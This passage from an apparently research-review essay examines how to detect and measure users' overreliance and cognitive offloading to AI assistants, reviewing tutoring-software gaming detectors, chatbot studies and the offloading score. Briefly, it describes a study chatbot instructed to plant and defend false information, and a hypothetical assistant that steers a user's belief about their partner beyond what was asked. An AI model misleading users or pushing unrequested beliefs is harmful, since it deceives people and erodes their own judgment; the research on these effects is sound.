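There is little evidence that users lose an existing skill beyond the Polish study, which the Norwegian trial did not confirm. Yao also cites research at an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in work for which they were still responsible. Neither the polyp-marking system nor the accounting software was a chatbot. A system that marks polyps takes over part of a visual search, whereas a chatbot can take over planning and diagnosis. Airline pilots kept mental skills of this kind less well than their skill at the controls. Colonoscopy may therefore be a poor guide to what happens to a lawyer or programmer who has used a chatbot every day for five years.

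Evidence is scarce partly because few employers test how well experienced staff work without their tools. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular periods of work with the AI switched off. They propose this to preserve doctors' skills, but it would also show whether those skills were declining.

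## What can a model read from the user's behaviour?

Unlike an employer, who can switch off a tool, an assistant can rarely test what users do without it. It has to judge from what they type and, where the software records them, from their clicks, pauses and pasting. Developers of tutoring software faced the same problem long before chatbots, because pupils found ways to get answers from the software without learning the material.

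### Pupils who click through the hints

In the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program for school mathematics, pupils can ask for a series of hints on each step of a problem. The early hints can be abstract, but the last one gives the answer. A pupil can click through to the last hint in a few seconds and copy the answer. Aleven and Koedinger (2000), in *Limitations of Student Control*, called this hint abuse and linked it to poorer learning.

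Hint abuse and systematic guessing are forms of *gaming the system*, which means getting through a task by exploiting how the software works instead of thinking about the material. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces reports of this behaviour back to a 1973 paper on lessons given by teletype.

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) found that how often pupils gamed the tutor was as strongly related to their later test scores as their prior knowledge was. In *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Baker, Corbett and Koedinger (2004) report that pupils who frequently gamed the tutor learned about two-thirds as much as similar pupils who did not.

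Baker, Corbett and colleagues built a detector that looks for gaming in the tutor's logs. *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* describes an improved version. The detector uses 26 features of each action, such as which box or menu the pupil used, how long the action took, and how many mistakes the pupil had made on that skill in earlier problems. Classroom observers separately recorded how much each pupil gamed. The researchers trained a statistical model to estimate whether each action was gaming, so that each pupil's total matched the observers' records as closely as possible.

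The researchers also compared the labels with how much the pupils learned. Some pupils gamed the system and learned little, while others gamed it with no sign of harm, perhaps because they were rushing through steps they already knew. The detector got much better at telling these two groups apart when the researchers trained it to find only those who gamed and learned little.

The detector's score is the probability that it picks out the harmful gamer when shown one harmful gamer and one pupil whom nobody saw gaming. Guessing would score 0.5.

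| Trained on | Used on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 pupils, scatterplot lesson | Same pupils, same lesson | 0.85 |
| 2003 pupils, scatterplot lesson | 2004 pupils, same lesson | 0.76 |
| 2004 pupils, scatterplot lesson | Same pupils, same lesson | 0.92 |
| 2004 pupils, scatterplot lesson | Same pupils, geometry lesson | 0.55 |
| 2004 pupils, geometry lesson | Same pupils, scatterplot lesson | 0.53 |

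The detector worked fairly well on new pupils, even though the 2004 pupils gamed 88 percent more often than the 2003 pupils. It was hardly better than guessing on a new lesson. The observers had noticed no difference in how pupils gamed the two lessons, but the behaviour produced different patterns in the logs. In the scatterplot lesson, one of the best signs of gaming was a quick action on a step that needed a number. In the geometry lesson, it was several brief requests for help in quick succession.

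By 2008, the group had a version that worked on new lessons, but these were still mathematics lessons in the same family of software. A chat assistant deals with essays, code and tax questions, so a detector trained on one kind of conversation would need testing on each of the others. It would also need retesting over time, because chat assistants change every few months. *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, by Levin, Baker and colleagues, raises this concern about tutoring programs, whose screens and log formats change over the years.

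Even a detector with a score of 0.85 would make many mistakes if an assistant used it to decide whom to warn. It might catch three-quarters of harmful gamers while wrongly flagging a quarter of everyone else. If one pupil in ten is a harmful gamer, it would flag 75 harmful gamers and 225 others among 1,000 pupils, so three out of four warnings would go to the wrong pupil.

Pupils may also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Baker recalls that a colleague's pupils stopped gaming the system in the laboratory when she told them to, whereas pupils in real classrooms typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Baker and colleagues warn that a detector will soon stop working if pupils have a reason to learn how to fool it. A chatbot that gave full solutions only to users who showed an attempt would probably receive many fake attempts.

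### When going straight to the answer is studying

Some pupils who click through to the last hint may want a worked example, which can be a good way to learn. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, tried to identify these pupils by how long they thought about the hint. The log doesn't record thinking, so they estimated it:

(time from hint to answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on a next step)

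The second bracket accounts for some pupils typing the answer first and then working out why it was right. The "usual time" comes from steps that follow a step the pupil solved without the last hint. The researchers used each pupil's fastest answer, which took about a second, as the typing time.

Among 18 pupils, those who thought longer about the last hint learned more (correlation 0.48). Total time in the tutor correlated less strongly with learning (0.23). In another group of 19 pupils, who had to justify their answers by naming a theorem, the correlation between thinking time and learning was 0.41. The groups were small, and conscientious pupils may both spend longer on hints and learn more for other reasons. Still, after the same click, some pupils studied the hint and others copied it, much as some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment studied the code they had asked for and others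 just used it.

Thinking time would be harder to estimate in a chat. In a hypothetical example from Shih and colleagues, a pupil takes 15 seconds to answer after a hint, but spends 11 of them looking at the clock and thinking about a date. The researchers used medians so that a few such distractions wouldn't matter, which works when a pupil completes many short steps. But a chat may contain only four or five messages, and the user may take a lunch break between two of them.

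### Mouse movements and planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Chang Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in people using a chatbot. (This study is separate from the fraction experiments.) They recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks: ranking 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

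The researchers instructed the GPT-4-based chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts from the article and 20 false travel details, and to defend these errors. For the article and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final answer. For the ranking, it was how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded scrolling, clicks, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds. They turned every action into 37 numbers describing its type, time and page, along with details such as the length of any pasted text. A neural network then compressed each segment into 64 numbers from which it could approximately rebuild the original. Segments with similar behaviour got similar numbers, so a clustering program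 could group them.

This produced 154 groups. The researchers kept 54 whose members had similar overreliance scores in the training data and in data they had set aside. Eighteen of the 54 had unusually high or low scores, and the other 36 did not. The researchers then examined typical segments from the 18 and described five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
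|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Trip | Paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Paste one to three times and sometimes edit afterwards |
| Reading the task | Article, trip | No distinctive pattern | Read through the task page at the start |
| Consulting the answer | Ranking | Look back at the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then place several items on their own |
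| Editing | Article | Scroll quickly to obvious places and paste long passages | Change particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Pause, then write and rewrite a follow-up question | No distinctive pattern |

Chang Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model from these patterns, and they don't report how often the patterns would classify a person correctly. None of the patterns appeared in all three tasks, and some came from very few people. A 15-minute task produces about 840 overlapping one-minute segments per person, so even a large group of segments may reflect the habits of only a few participants.

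The link between pasting and overreliance also comes partly from how overreliance is scored. Anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error and doesn't edit it will keep the error. That is a real failure, but it doesn't show that frequent pasting is a bad sign when the chatbot is right.

The hesitation pattern is more surprising because the nine people who showed it doubted the chatbot and asked it sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet still had high overreliance. One described arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Chang Liu and colleagues suggest that such people sensed a problem but failed to check another source. However, the ranking task didn't allow outside sources, and the researchers had told the chatbot to stick to its answers. The same questions might have worked on an assistant that admits its mistakes.

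An assistant that receives only the user's messages has no record of most of this behaviour, such as whether the user read the task first, looked back at an answer, or edited the text after pasting it. Follow-up questions do appear in the messages, but in this study the people who hesitated and then asked one were more likely to be overrelying.

### What students type

Users' messages give some indication of what they will do with an answer. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues analysed 315 conversations in which university students used ChatGPT for quiz questions in autumn 2023, and tried to predict whether a student would follow its advice. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 52 percent of the time. The best classifier that used only the text of the conversation reached 71 percent. The best one that used behaviour, such as timing and how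 closely the student's message matched the quiz question, reached 78 percent, and adding the text didn't improve on that.

The researchers held back a fifth of the conversations for this test, or about 63, so the difference between 71 and 78 percent is four conversations. The most useful feature was the similarity between the student's message and the quiz question. Knowing whether the student asked about a concept, a procedure or a calculation barely helped.

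Users can follow advice and still think for themselves, though. Two of the students asked ChatGPT almost the same question about the formula relating heat to entropy, and it gave both the same one, heat divided by temperature. One student divided 100 by 293 and got the right answer. The other divided 100 by 20, apparently because they left the temperature in Celsius. An assistant could not have told from their questions which of them knew how to use the formula.

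*Patterns of Student Cognitive Offloading to AI in Higher Education* tries to measure how much thinking students hand over, using 3,047 ChatGPT messages that 46 undergraduates sent over a semester. A language model sorted the messages using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. The most common level was "analyse", at 27 percent, and the paper interprets this as a sign that students routinely outsource complex thinking. But students may also ask for analysis after doing some themselves, for example by sending their own comparison of two theories and asking whether it holds up.

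The researchers therefore coded offloading separately from Bloom's levels in a smaller sample of 1,140 messages from 16 students. They labelled conversations by hand as showing no, light or heavy offloading. Heavy offloading was concentrated in conversations where students wanted something created, such as an argument or code. It was also more common among students with high grades, while students with lower grades tended towards light offloading or none.

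One or two enthusiastic users could produce that result in a sample of 16. If it is real, strong students may be handing over work they could do themselves, or AI may have helped them earn their grades. The study didn't measure learning, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The result is at least a reason not to treat heavy offloading as a sign that a student is struggling.

The same student may also use an assistant in very different ways. *Learning to Live with AI* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies five kinds of use in 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates over an academic year, including getting academic work done, reflecting on one's own thinking and testing how far to trust ChatGPT. Students switched between them to suit their purpose. A detector should therefore judge each exchange rather than label the person, because such a label would often be wrong.

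### How much students ask and what they ask

An assistant can easily count a user's messages. *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing* (Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a count misses. In the study, 97 university students read two texts with opposing views on predictive modelling in education and wrote an essay combining them. They could use a chatbot next to the writing area, but 12 chose not to.

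The researchers grouped students by prior knowledge and the number of prompts they sent. Students in the group with the fewest prompts, about two each, wrote 80 percent of their essay's sentences themselves. The group that averaged ten prompts wrote 30 percent, and the group that averaged 25 wrote 2 percent. These figures probably overstate how much some students wrote, because the researchers identified the chatbot's sentences by matching wording and could have counted a close paraphrase as the student's own.

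They then coded the content of all 564 prompts. A prompt was *active* if the student gave the work some direction, as in "I think the main ideas of text B are — am I right?" It was *passive* if the student left the work to the chatbot, as in "Create an outline". The researchers also recorded whether a prompt concerned a detail, such as a word or paragraph, or a whole text. Grouping the students by these codes gave a different picture:

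| What students mainly did | Students | Active prompts | Prompts per student | Sentences they wrote themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what words and concepts meant | 17 | 81% | 2.9 | 91% |
| Directed the structure and the writing | 12 | 36% | 12.9 | 24% |
| Asked for summaries and for facts from the texts | 15 | 12% | 8.9 | 58% |
| Handed over whole tasks | 41 | 4% | 5.5 | 61% |
| Worked without the chatbot | 12 | none | 0 | 100% |

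The largest group's chatbot use would look moderate if measured by prompt count, but its members gave the chatbot almost no direction. The students who directed the structure sent more than twice as many prompts and took a more active part in the work. Poquet and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of prompts may not be enough, because students who send the same number can offload in very different ways.

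But the students who directed the structure also wrote the smallest share of their essays. One reason may be that the "active" code is broad. It covers both telling the chatbot to move the last paragraph to the beginning and proposing the main ideas of a text and asking whether they are right, though only the second requires understanding the text. The researchers didn't compare the groups' learning, so it isn't known whether students learn more from directing a chatbot's writing than from leaving it to write.

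The codes are also hard to apply consistently. Agreement between an expert and a panel of three AI agents was just over 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An assistant that coded its own conversations would make similar mistakes.

### Six turns of one conversation

Suppose a student has to write a report on whether a town should make its buses free, and sends an assistant six messages:

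| Turn | What happens | Who sets the plan | Who makes the first attempt | What the student asks for | Does the student question the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student asks how to organise the report. The assistant suggests sections on cost, traffic and fairness. | Assistant | Assistant | A result | No |
| 2 | The student sends a paragraph on cost and asks what is weak about it. The assistant replies that it ignores the money saved by not selling tickets. | Assistant, through its outline | Student | Reasons | No |
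| 3 | The student has looked up the town's accounts and asks why that matters when fares bring in ten times as much. | Student | Student | Reasons | Yes, with a fact |
| 4 | The student asks for the section on traffic. The assistant writes it and states that free buses cut car traffic by a third. | Assistant, through its outline | Assistant | A result | No |
| 5 | The student asks whether a third is too high. The assistant defends the figure. | Student | Neither | Reasons | Yes, with a suspicion |
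| 6 | The student says that makes sense and asks for a conclusion. | Assistant, through its outline | Assistant | A result | No |

The best-supported sign that the student is still thinking is that they make the first attempt. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, people who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more. Experiments on generation also show that trying to produce an answer can improve learning. But an assistant sees only the attempts that users send. Before asking for the traffic section at turn 4, the student may have spent 20 minutes on a draft and deleted it. A visible attempt, if the student wrote it, is therefore stronger evidence that they are thinking than a missing attempt is that they aren't.

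There is some evidence that asking for reasons differs from asking for results. In the fraction and programming experiments, people who asked for hints or concepts did better than people who asked for answers or fixes, but they chose what to ask, so the type of request may not have caused the difference. A request for a result can also lead to studying. If the student had followed turn 4 by asking how the argument in the traffic section worked, turn 4 would look more like a request for a worked example. A classifier that sorts each request by how much of the answer it asks for, like the one Maier and colleagues built, would need the later messages to detect this.

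The evidence on questioning the output is mixed. At turn 3, the student checks the reply against a figure from the town's accounts. At turn 5, the student has only a suspicion, takes it to the same assistant that supplied the number, and gives up when the assistant defends its answer. The hesitant people in Chang Liu's study did the same. A program that searched for expressions of doubt would treat the two turns alike. Questions backed by outside information are plausibly a better sign, but the study didn't compare the two kinds of question.

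There is little evidence that the number of messages a user sends is a sign of lost learning. In Poquet's study, it was related to how much of their essays the students wrote, but in Wu's puzzles, the number of requests didn't predict improvement. A burst of quick requests with no attempt in between is a more promising sign, because researchers have linked that behaviour to poor learning in tutoring software. It would still need testing in chats, where a fast typist with several small questions could produce the same burst. The evidence on pasting in the question word for word supports it only as a sign that the student will follow the advice.

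Who sets the plan is so far only a plausible sign of whether the model is doing the user's thinking. Poquet's codes come closest to measuring it, but nobody has tested whether they relate to learning. Who sets the plan is still worth tracking, because the airline pilots who had relied on a navigation computer had more trouble keeping track of what to do next than operating the equipment. A student who always works from someone else's outline gets no practice deciding what matters. Anyone who classifies whole conversations, as Anthropic does with real ones, also has to decide how much weight to give each turn. Turn 1 was only one of six requests, but it set the topic of the whole report.

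## Can the share of thinking handed over be measured?

Frequent pasting or a missing first attempt may suggest that a user has handed over some thinking, but neither shows how much. The offloading score is an attempt to measure the amount. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compare what a person did while using an AI tool to what an average person would have had to do without one.

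### From a screen recording to a number

The calculation starts from a recording of the person's mouse, keyboard and screen. Software cuts the recording wherever the screen changes noticeably. Language models then describe the pieces and group them into *n* steps, such as sending a prompt or testing a button. A model also picks out the steps that involved AI and replaces each one with the steps an average person would have needed to get to the same point unaided. This reconstructed version has *m* steps, and the score is

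(m − n) / m

Suppose a developer adds a feature to an app in 12 steps, two of which involve AI. The model estimates that those two would have taken ten steps by hand. The other ten are unchanged, so the reconstructed version has 20 steps. The score is (20 − 12) / 20 = 0.4, which means AI spared the developer an estimated 40 percent of the steps.

The score, unlike a count of prompts, distinguishes between asking for a whole login page and asking for a new variable name, because the login page request replaces far more steps.

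### A test with deadlines

Padmakumar and colleagues tested their score by varying time pressure, because they had no true measure of reliance to compare it with and earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when rushed. They hired 40 freelance developers to build a small web app, such as a break timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four.

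| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load, out of 7 | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |

The offloading score distinguished the two groups, while the share of AI code and self-reported load did not. But the share of AI code came close, and in a study this small, the difference between 0.018 and 0.072 is only weak evidence that the offloading score is the better measure.

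The last row is more of a problem, because the share of steps that involved AI also distinguished the groups and requires no reconstruction. If a program replaced every AI-assisted step with six steps, regardless of what happened in it, the average shares in the table would give scores of about 0.45 and 0.33, almost what the researchers found. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that most of the difference came from the share of steps that involved AI. The experiment gives little evidence that estimating the unaided work adds anything.

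It is also unclear whether the rushed developers handed over more thinking. The two groups took about the same number of AI-assisted steps on average (17 and 18), but the group with four hours took more steps without AI. If the developer in the earlier example took ten more steps to test the feature without AI, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.27, even though AI had done the same work.

### Are the reconstructed steps right?

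Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the developers to each rate five reconstructions from their own sessions on a five-point scale. They counted over 85 percent as plausible, but this includes ratings of 3, the neutral midpoint. Just over 60 percent received a 4 or 5. Even a plausible reconstruction can have too many or too few steps, and the score depends on the number of steps.

The scores are at least repeatable. They changed little when the researchers used a smaller model for the reconstruction or reworded a fifth of the steps. But a repeatable method can still be wrong, and an example on the project's web page, also called *Offloading Score*, appears to contain a mistake. A developer asks AI how to add a recipe search and reads its plan. The reconstruction model replaces this step with seven, including writing the search function and testing it in a browser, but the developer goes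 on to write and test the code anyway. The plan clearly spared the developer only two of the seven steps, reading the documentation and deciding where the new parts should go.

The page shows five steps from this session, one of them AI-assisted. Replacing that step with seven steps gives this part of the session a score of 6/11 (0.55), while replacing it with two gives 1/6 (0.17).

The method also reconstructs steps for AI answers that the developer rejected, even though the developer then did the work alone. The reconstructions were longest for answers that developers challenged or debugged, so arguing with the AI can raise someone's score, although it usually shows that they are thinking.

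### Does a high score mean less understanding?

After finishing, the developers answered ten questions about their app, such as how it stored the history of past sessions. A language model graded the answers against the code. The correlation between the offloading score and adequate recall (an average of at least a third of full marks) was −0.145. The best of the other measures had a correlation of −0.101. With 40 people, correlations this weak could easily be due to chance.

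The correlation reached −0.440 only after the researchers excluded the 30 percent of users who had moderate to high offloading scores but remembered their code well. These users contradicted the idea that more offloading goes with less understanding.

Removing such people produces a negative correlation even where there is no relationship at all. Imagine 40 developers, 20 with high offloading scores and 20 with low ones, and suppose that half of each group remember their code well. Offloading and memory are then unrelated. If you remove the ten who have high scores and good memories, the correlation among the other 30 is −0.5. So the figure of −0.440 is not evidence that offloading reduces understanding. (The two correlations also seem to use different measures, a pass or fail for the first and the average mark for the second.)

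Five of the 11 people set aside said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. One described planning back and forth with the model, "not wanting to limit themselves to one line of thinking". By contrast, four of seven developers with high scores and poor recall said they could have done the work themselves but used AI out of habit or to save time. Some who gave wrong answers had not known that their app contained certain features.

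Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that high reliance can be appropriate when people use AI to learn. This is plausible and resembles a result from Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where the programmers who had code written for them and then studied it did well on the quiz. But the other six people in the group did not give learning as their reason, and the researchers defined the group by how well its members did. A fair test would identify the learners first and then measure their recall.

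The paper also proposes a cut-off score, calculated without the excluded people, above which reliance counts as overreliance. An assistant couldn't apply it to a new user because it wouldn't know whether that user belonged to the excluded group.

### What a count of steps leaves out

The score counts every step equally, however much thought it takes. Having AI decide how to organise a database might replace two steps, while having it restyle eight buttons might replace eight steps. The second request would raise the score more, even though the first hands over the harder decision. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that some mental effort never shows on a screen.

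The "average user" in the reconstruction may also be very different from the actual user. In the 12-step example, an expert might have needed only four steps in place of the two that involved AI, which would make the score 0.14. A beginner might have needed 20, which would make it 0.6. The developers who didn't know how to build a feature might never have built it without AI, so there would be no unaided steps to count. The researchers chose an average user because a short history of one person's work gives a noisy estimate, and they suggest personalised reconstructions as a next step.

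Recording a screen is also intrusive. The 40 developers were paid and had agreed to be recorded for a single task. On an ordinary working day, the software would also capture private messages, client documents and whatever else was open, and an employer might want to see the results. Without a recording, a chat assistant would have to guess the steps from the chat messages.

Some of these errors matter a great deal in an estimate of how much thinking one person handed over. They would matter less to a company comparing two versions of a tool on the same tasks, since they would affect both versions.

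### Can people judge it themselves?

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, asking the developers how much of the thinking they had done themselves and how much the model had done. The answers correlated only weakly with the offloading score (0.23), which could mean that the developers misjudged their share or that the score was inaccurate.

Time is easier to check than thinking. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 1,237 people and tasks that take under five minutes, such as finding a spelling mistake. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and another did them either with or without it. The predictions were accurate for unaided work, but tasks with the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted. The chatbot saved no significant time overall, but it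 made the tasks feel easier, and the researchers suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time.

The same team ran a larger set of experiments with 2,691 people, which Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. One of them compared predictions with results for both time and effort:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone, seconds | 99.0 | 93.7 |
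| Time with the chatbot, seconds | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved, seconds | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| Effort saved, on a seven-point scale | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People overestimated the time saved by using AI because they didn't allow for writing the prompt and reading the reply. They also overestimated the effort saved, because they expected working alone to be harder than it was. This second mistake affects estimates of the share of thinking handed over, since anyone who overestimates the unaided work will also overestimate how much of it AI spared them.

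Experience didn't correct these beliefs. People required to use the chatbot for two tasks chose it for 44.5 percent of the next tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for people who had worked alone. The chatbot group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that people underestimate how often they use AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. People used it for 47 percent of tasks, compared with a "predicted" 33 percent. The 33 percent comes from asking a different group how they would *prefer* to do each task, which isn't a forecast. The people doing the tasks also had a chatbot directly below the answer box, and a single prompt counted as using AI, even if it was only to check an answer.

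These experiments compare groups, so they can't show whether any one person misjudged their own work. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked the same developers before and after to estimate how AI affected their speed. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), they expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but it had made them 19 percent slower.

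That trial used the tools of early 2025. In a later experiment, METR (2026) found some signs that AI now saves developers time, but many of them avoided tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the size of the saving is unclear. The earlier slowdown is probably out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helped or hindered them on work they have just finished.

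People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, developers finished a programming task 56 percent faster but estimated the gain at about 35 percent. Researchers therefore can't correct users' reports simply by scaling them down. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been.

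### Who decided what to make?

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) measures AI's part in deciding what to make, which steps and minutes don't show, from the conversation alone. Its method, CoTrace, uses language models to break what the user and the AI are making into small requirements that someone could check. For a day out in New York, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. CoTrace then traces who introduced each requirement and whether something the other party wrote prompted it.

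In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, AI models accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the contributions that shaped the goals and 96 to 99 percent of the work of carrying them out. Models rarely set the overall goal, but they contributed more as the decisions became more specific. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

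The AI's work often influenced users' own requirements as well. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had introduced. When the AI had influenced one, it was most often by producing a draft or some code that made the user think of something to add or change. It is hard to say whose idea such a requirement is, because the user may never have thought of it without the draft but still had to notice what was missing.

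Kim and colleagues tested whether people know their own share by having ten people plan a trip with AI and rate both sides' contributions before and after seeing the analysis. After seeing it, participants rated their own part in carrying out the work 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. One said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Their ratings of their own part in shaping the goals rose by 0.2 points on average, though some fell.

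Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, cite the figure of 11 to 26 percent as evidence that users overestimate their own contributions, but it can't show that because nobody asked the people in those conversations for an estimate. The trip planners seem to have overestimated how much of the work they carried out, but not how much they shaped the goals. The finding about work carried out is tentative, because the ten participants had just seen a chart of their contributions and may have adjusted their answers to match it.

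People can notice AI's influence when its suggestions are explicit. In an image-editing study, *Who Shaped What?* (2026), 14 of 20 participants rated their own creative contribution lower when AI suggested the edits than when they started the edits themselves. Participants could still identify what was theirs. One, who had added yellow boots after seeing the AI generate a yellow dress, attributed the colour to the dress but considered the boots their own decision. Choices that AI makes within a finished product, such as an itinerary, are easier to miss than explicit suggestions.

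This could become a bigger problem with agents, which carry out many actions on their own. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, models played both the user and the assistant. Assistants that had to send a message before each action contributed directly to 42.9 percent of the requirements, compared with 24.5 percent for assistants that could act without one. The second group may have made just as many choices without announcing them, and a method that relies on the conversation could easily miss those.

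People who agree on how much a student used AI may still disagree about how to mark the work. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and gave them the logs and the analysis of the same coursework. The two graders identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but for one student's work, one gave a mark of 0 and the other left the mark at 100.

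## What must a model know that the conversation may not show?

Even a complete record of who contributed what to a conversation leaves out what the user wants from the task, what they can already do, and what thinking they do elsewhere. Whether the help left the user worse off depends on all three.

An experienced programmer and a trainee might send an assistant the same request for a function that removes duplicate customers from a list. The programmer wants to save ten minutes and will notice if the code is wrong, while the trainee's manager set the task as practice. The offloading score would treat them alike because it assumes an average user. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviewed the main data on AI use and found no source that separates experts directing work they can evaluate from novices who can't.

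A model can misjudge a user's expertise from the wording of a message. Park, Tark and Gong (2026) note in *ExPerT* that experts may simplify a question to save time, and novices may use technical terms they don't fully understand.

### What the user wants, and what they do elsewhere

Kontorovich and Wallach (2026), in *What the submission does not show*, followed 23 students in a linear algebra course at a teacher education college in Israel. The course encouraged students to use chatbots. Each of three assignments included a problem to solve with a chatbot, and students handed in the chat with their solution. They collected 59 chats and sorted the 429 mathematical prompts in them by what the student asked the chatbot to do.

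In 53 of the 59 cases, the student submitted the chatbot's solution unchanged or with minor revisions, but the chats varied more. In 17 chats, students mainly asked the chatbot to solve the problem, and 16 of those ended in a solution close to the chatbot's. In 30 others, students mainly asked it to explain terms or check their own ideas, and 27 of those also ended in a solution close to the chatbot's. A teacher who read only the solutions could hardly have told the two groups apart.

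One student, whom the researchers call Hanna, had to say whether every square matrix is the sum of an upper and a lower triangular matrix. She asked the chatbot what decomposing a matrix meant, asked about another term in its reply, and gave it a conjecture to check. She asked for the solution only after that, and submitted it with small changes.

Kontorovich and Wallach argue that such offloading can serve the student's goal even when it doesn't serve the teacher's. A student who wants to understand why two matrices can multiply to zero might work through the question with the chatbot until they understand it, then let the chatbot write the proof the teacher wanted them to write. This is plausible, but the study didn't ask students about their goals or test what they had learned. The students also knew that their teacher would read the chats, so they may have asked some of the thoughtful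 questions to impress the teacher.

An assistant can see the chat and the solution it wrote, but these aren't enough to tell whether it is doing the student's thinking. Kontorovich and Wallach point out that a student may ask for an explanation because the last reply was unclear, because the assignment required one, or because they need text to hand in. The chat also doesn't show students' reasoning between prompts, when they may have checked their lecture notes or asked a classmate. Only four prompts openly rejected the chatbot's mathematics, but students may have doubted much more of it without typing anything. In four cases, the student set the chatbot's work aside and submitted something with no direct link to it. In ordinary use, an assistant would never learn this.

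### Whose goal should count?

An assistant that knew everyone's goals would still have to decide which goals it should serve. For example, a pupil with an exam on Friday might ask on Wednesday night for the answers to a page of fraction problems.

The case for giving the answers is that the pupil asked for them and knows things the assistant doesn't. They may already understand fractions, have a history essay to finish, or need sleep. Kontorovich and Wallach draw on research by Boekaerts, who argued that learners pursue their own well-being as well as mastery and often have to trade one against the other. Setting work aside can be part of managing that trade-off well. An assistant that overrules the request substitutes its guess for the pupil's judgment, and it would override adults' judgment in the same way.

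But people's present wishes can conflict with their longer-term aims. The chess players who could press a button to see the best move wanted to improve and knew that the button was holding them back, but they pressed it anyway. This is an argument for following what a user would want on reflection.

The assistant has to guess what the user would consider a well-spent evening, and a developer may easily mistake its own idea of one for the user's. An earlier statement by the user is much better evidence. If a pupil wrote on Monday, "Don't give me answers this week, even if I ask", and asks for answers on Wednesday, that request is exactly what the pupil was guarding against. Circumstances may have changed since Monday, so the pupil should be able to cancel the instruction.

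An institution's purpose matters because other people rely on it. Employers and patients use a qualification to judge what its holder can do. A medical student who skips the practice gives up some of their own learning, which is arguably their business, but they can't consent on behalf of the patients they will later treat.

However, institutions also set pointless work, and an assistant usually doesn't know their rules. In the linear algebra course, an assistant that assumed it shouldn't help with homework would have been wrong. Schools can also protect their purpose themselves, for example with supervised exams, without needing an assistant to police everyone who asks a math question.

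Whether a model should do what the user asks or protect the user's own skill seems to depend on who provides the assistant and who would be harmed if that skill were lost. A school can reasonably have its AI tutor follow the school's purpose, provided the pupils know. For a general assistant, the user's present wish is the better default unless the user has stated a longer-term aim. The case for overriding that wish is strongest when other people's safety will depend on the user's unaided skill, but the user's message will rarely reveal this.

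### Handing over a task and taking over a belief

A user may also come away with a belief they never asked for. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines *belief offloading* as relying on an AI system to form, maintain or revise a belief. The paper contrasts this with delegation, in which the user has the system do research but makes the final decision. For example, a user delegates if they ask for the arguments for and against free buses and then make up their own mind, but offloads the belief if they support free buses mainly because the assistant did.

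Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions. The person's belief must depend on what the AI wrote, the person must reason from that belief or act on it, and the belief must continue to guide them over time. In one of their examples, a user wants help only with wording a message to their partner about a problem in the relationship. The assistant helps but also suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument, and the belief that their partner doesn't respect them shapes later decisions.

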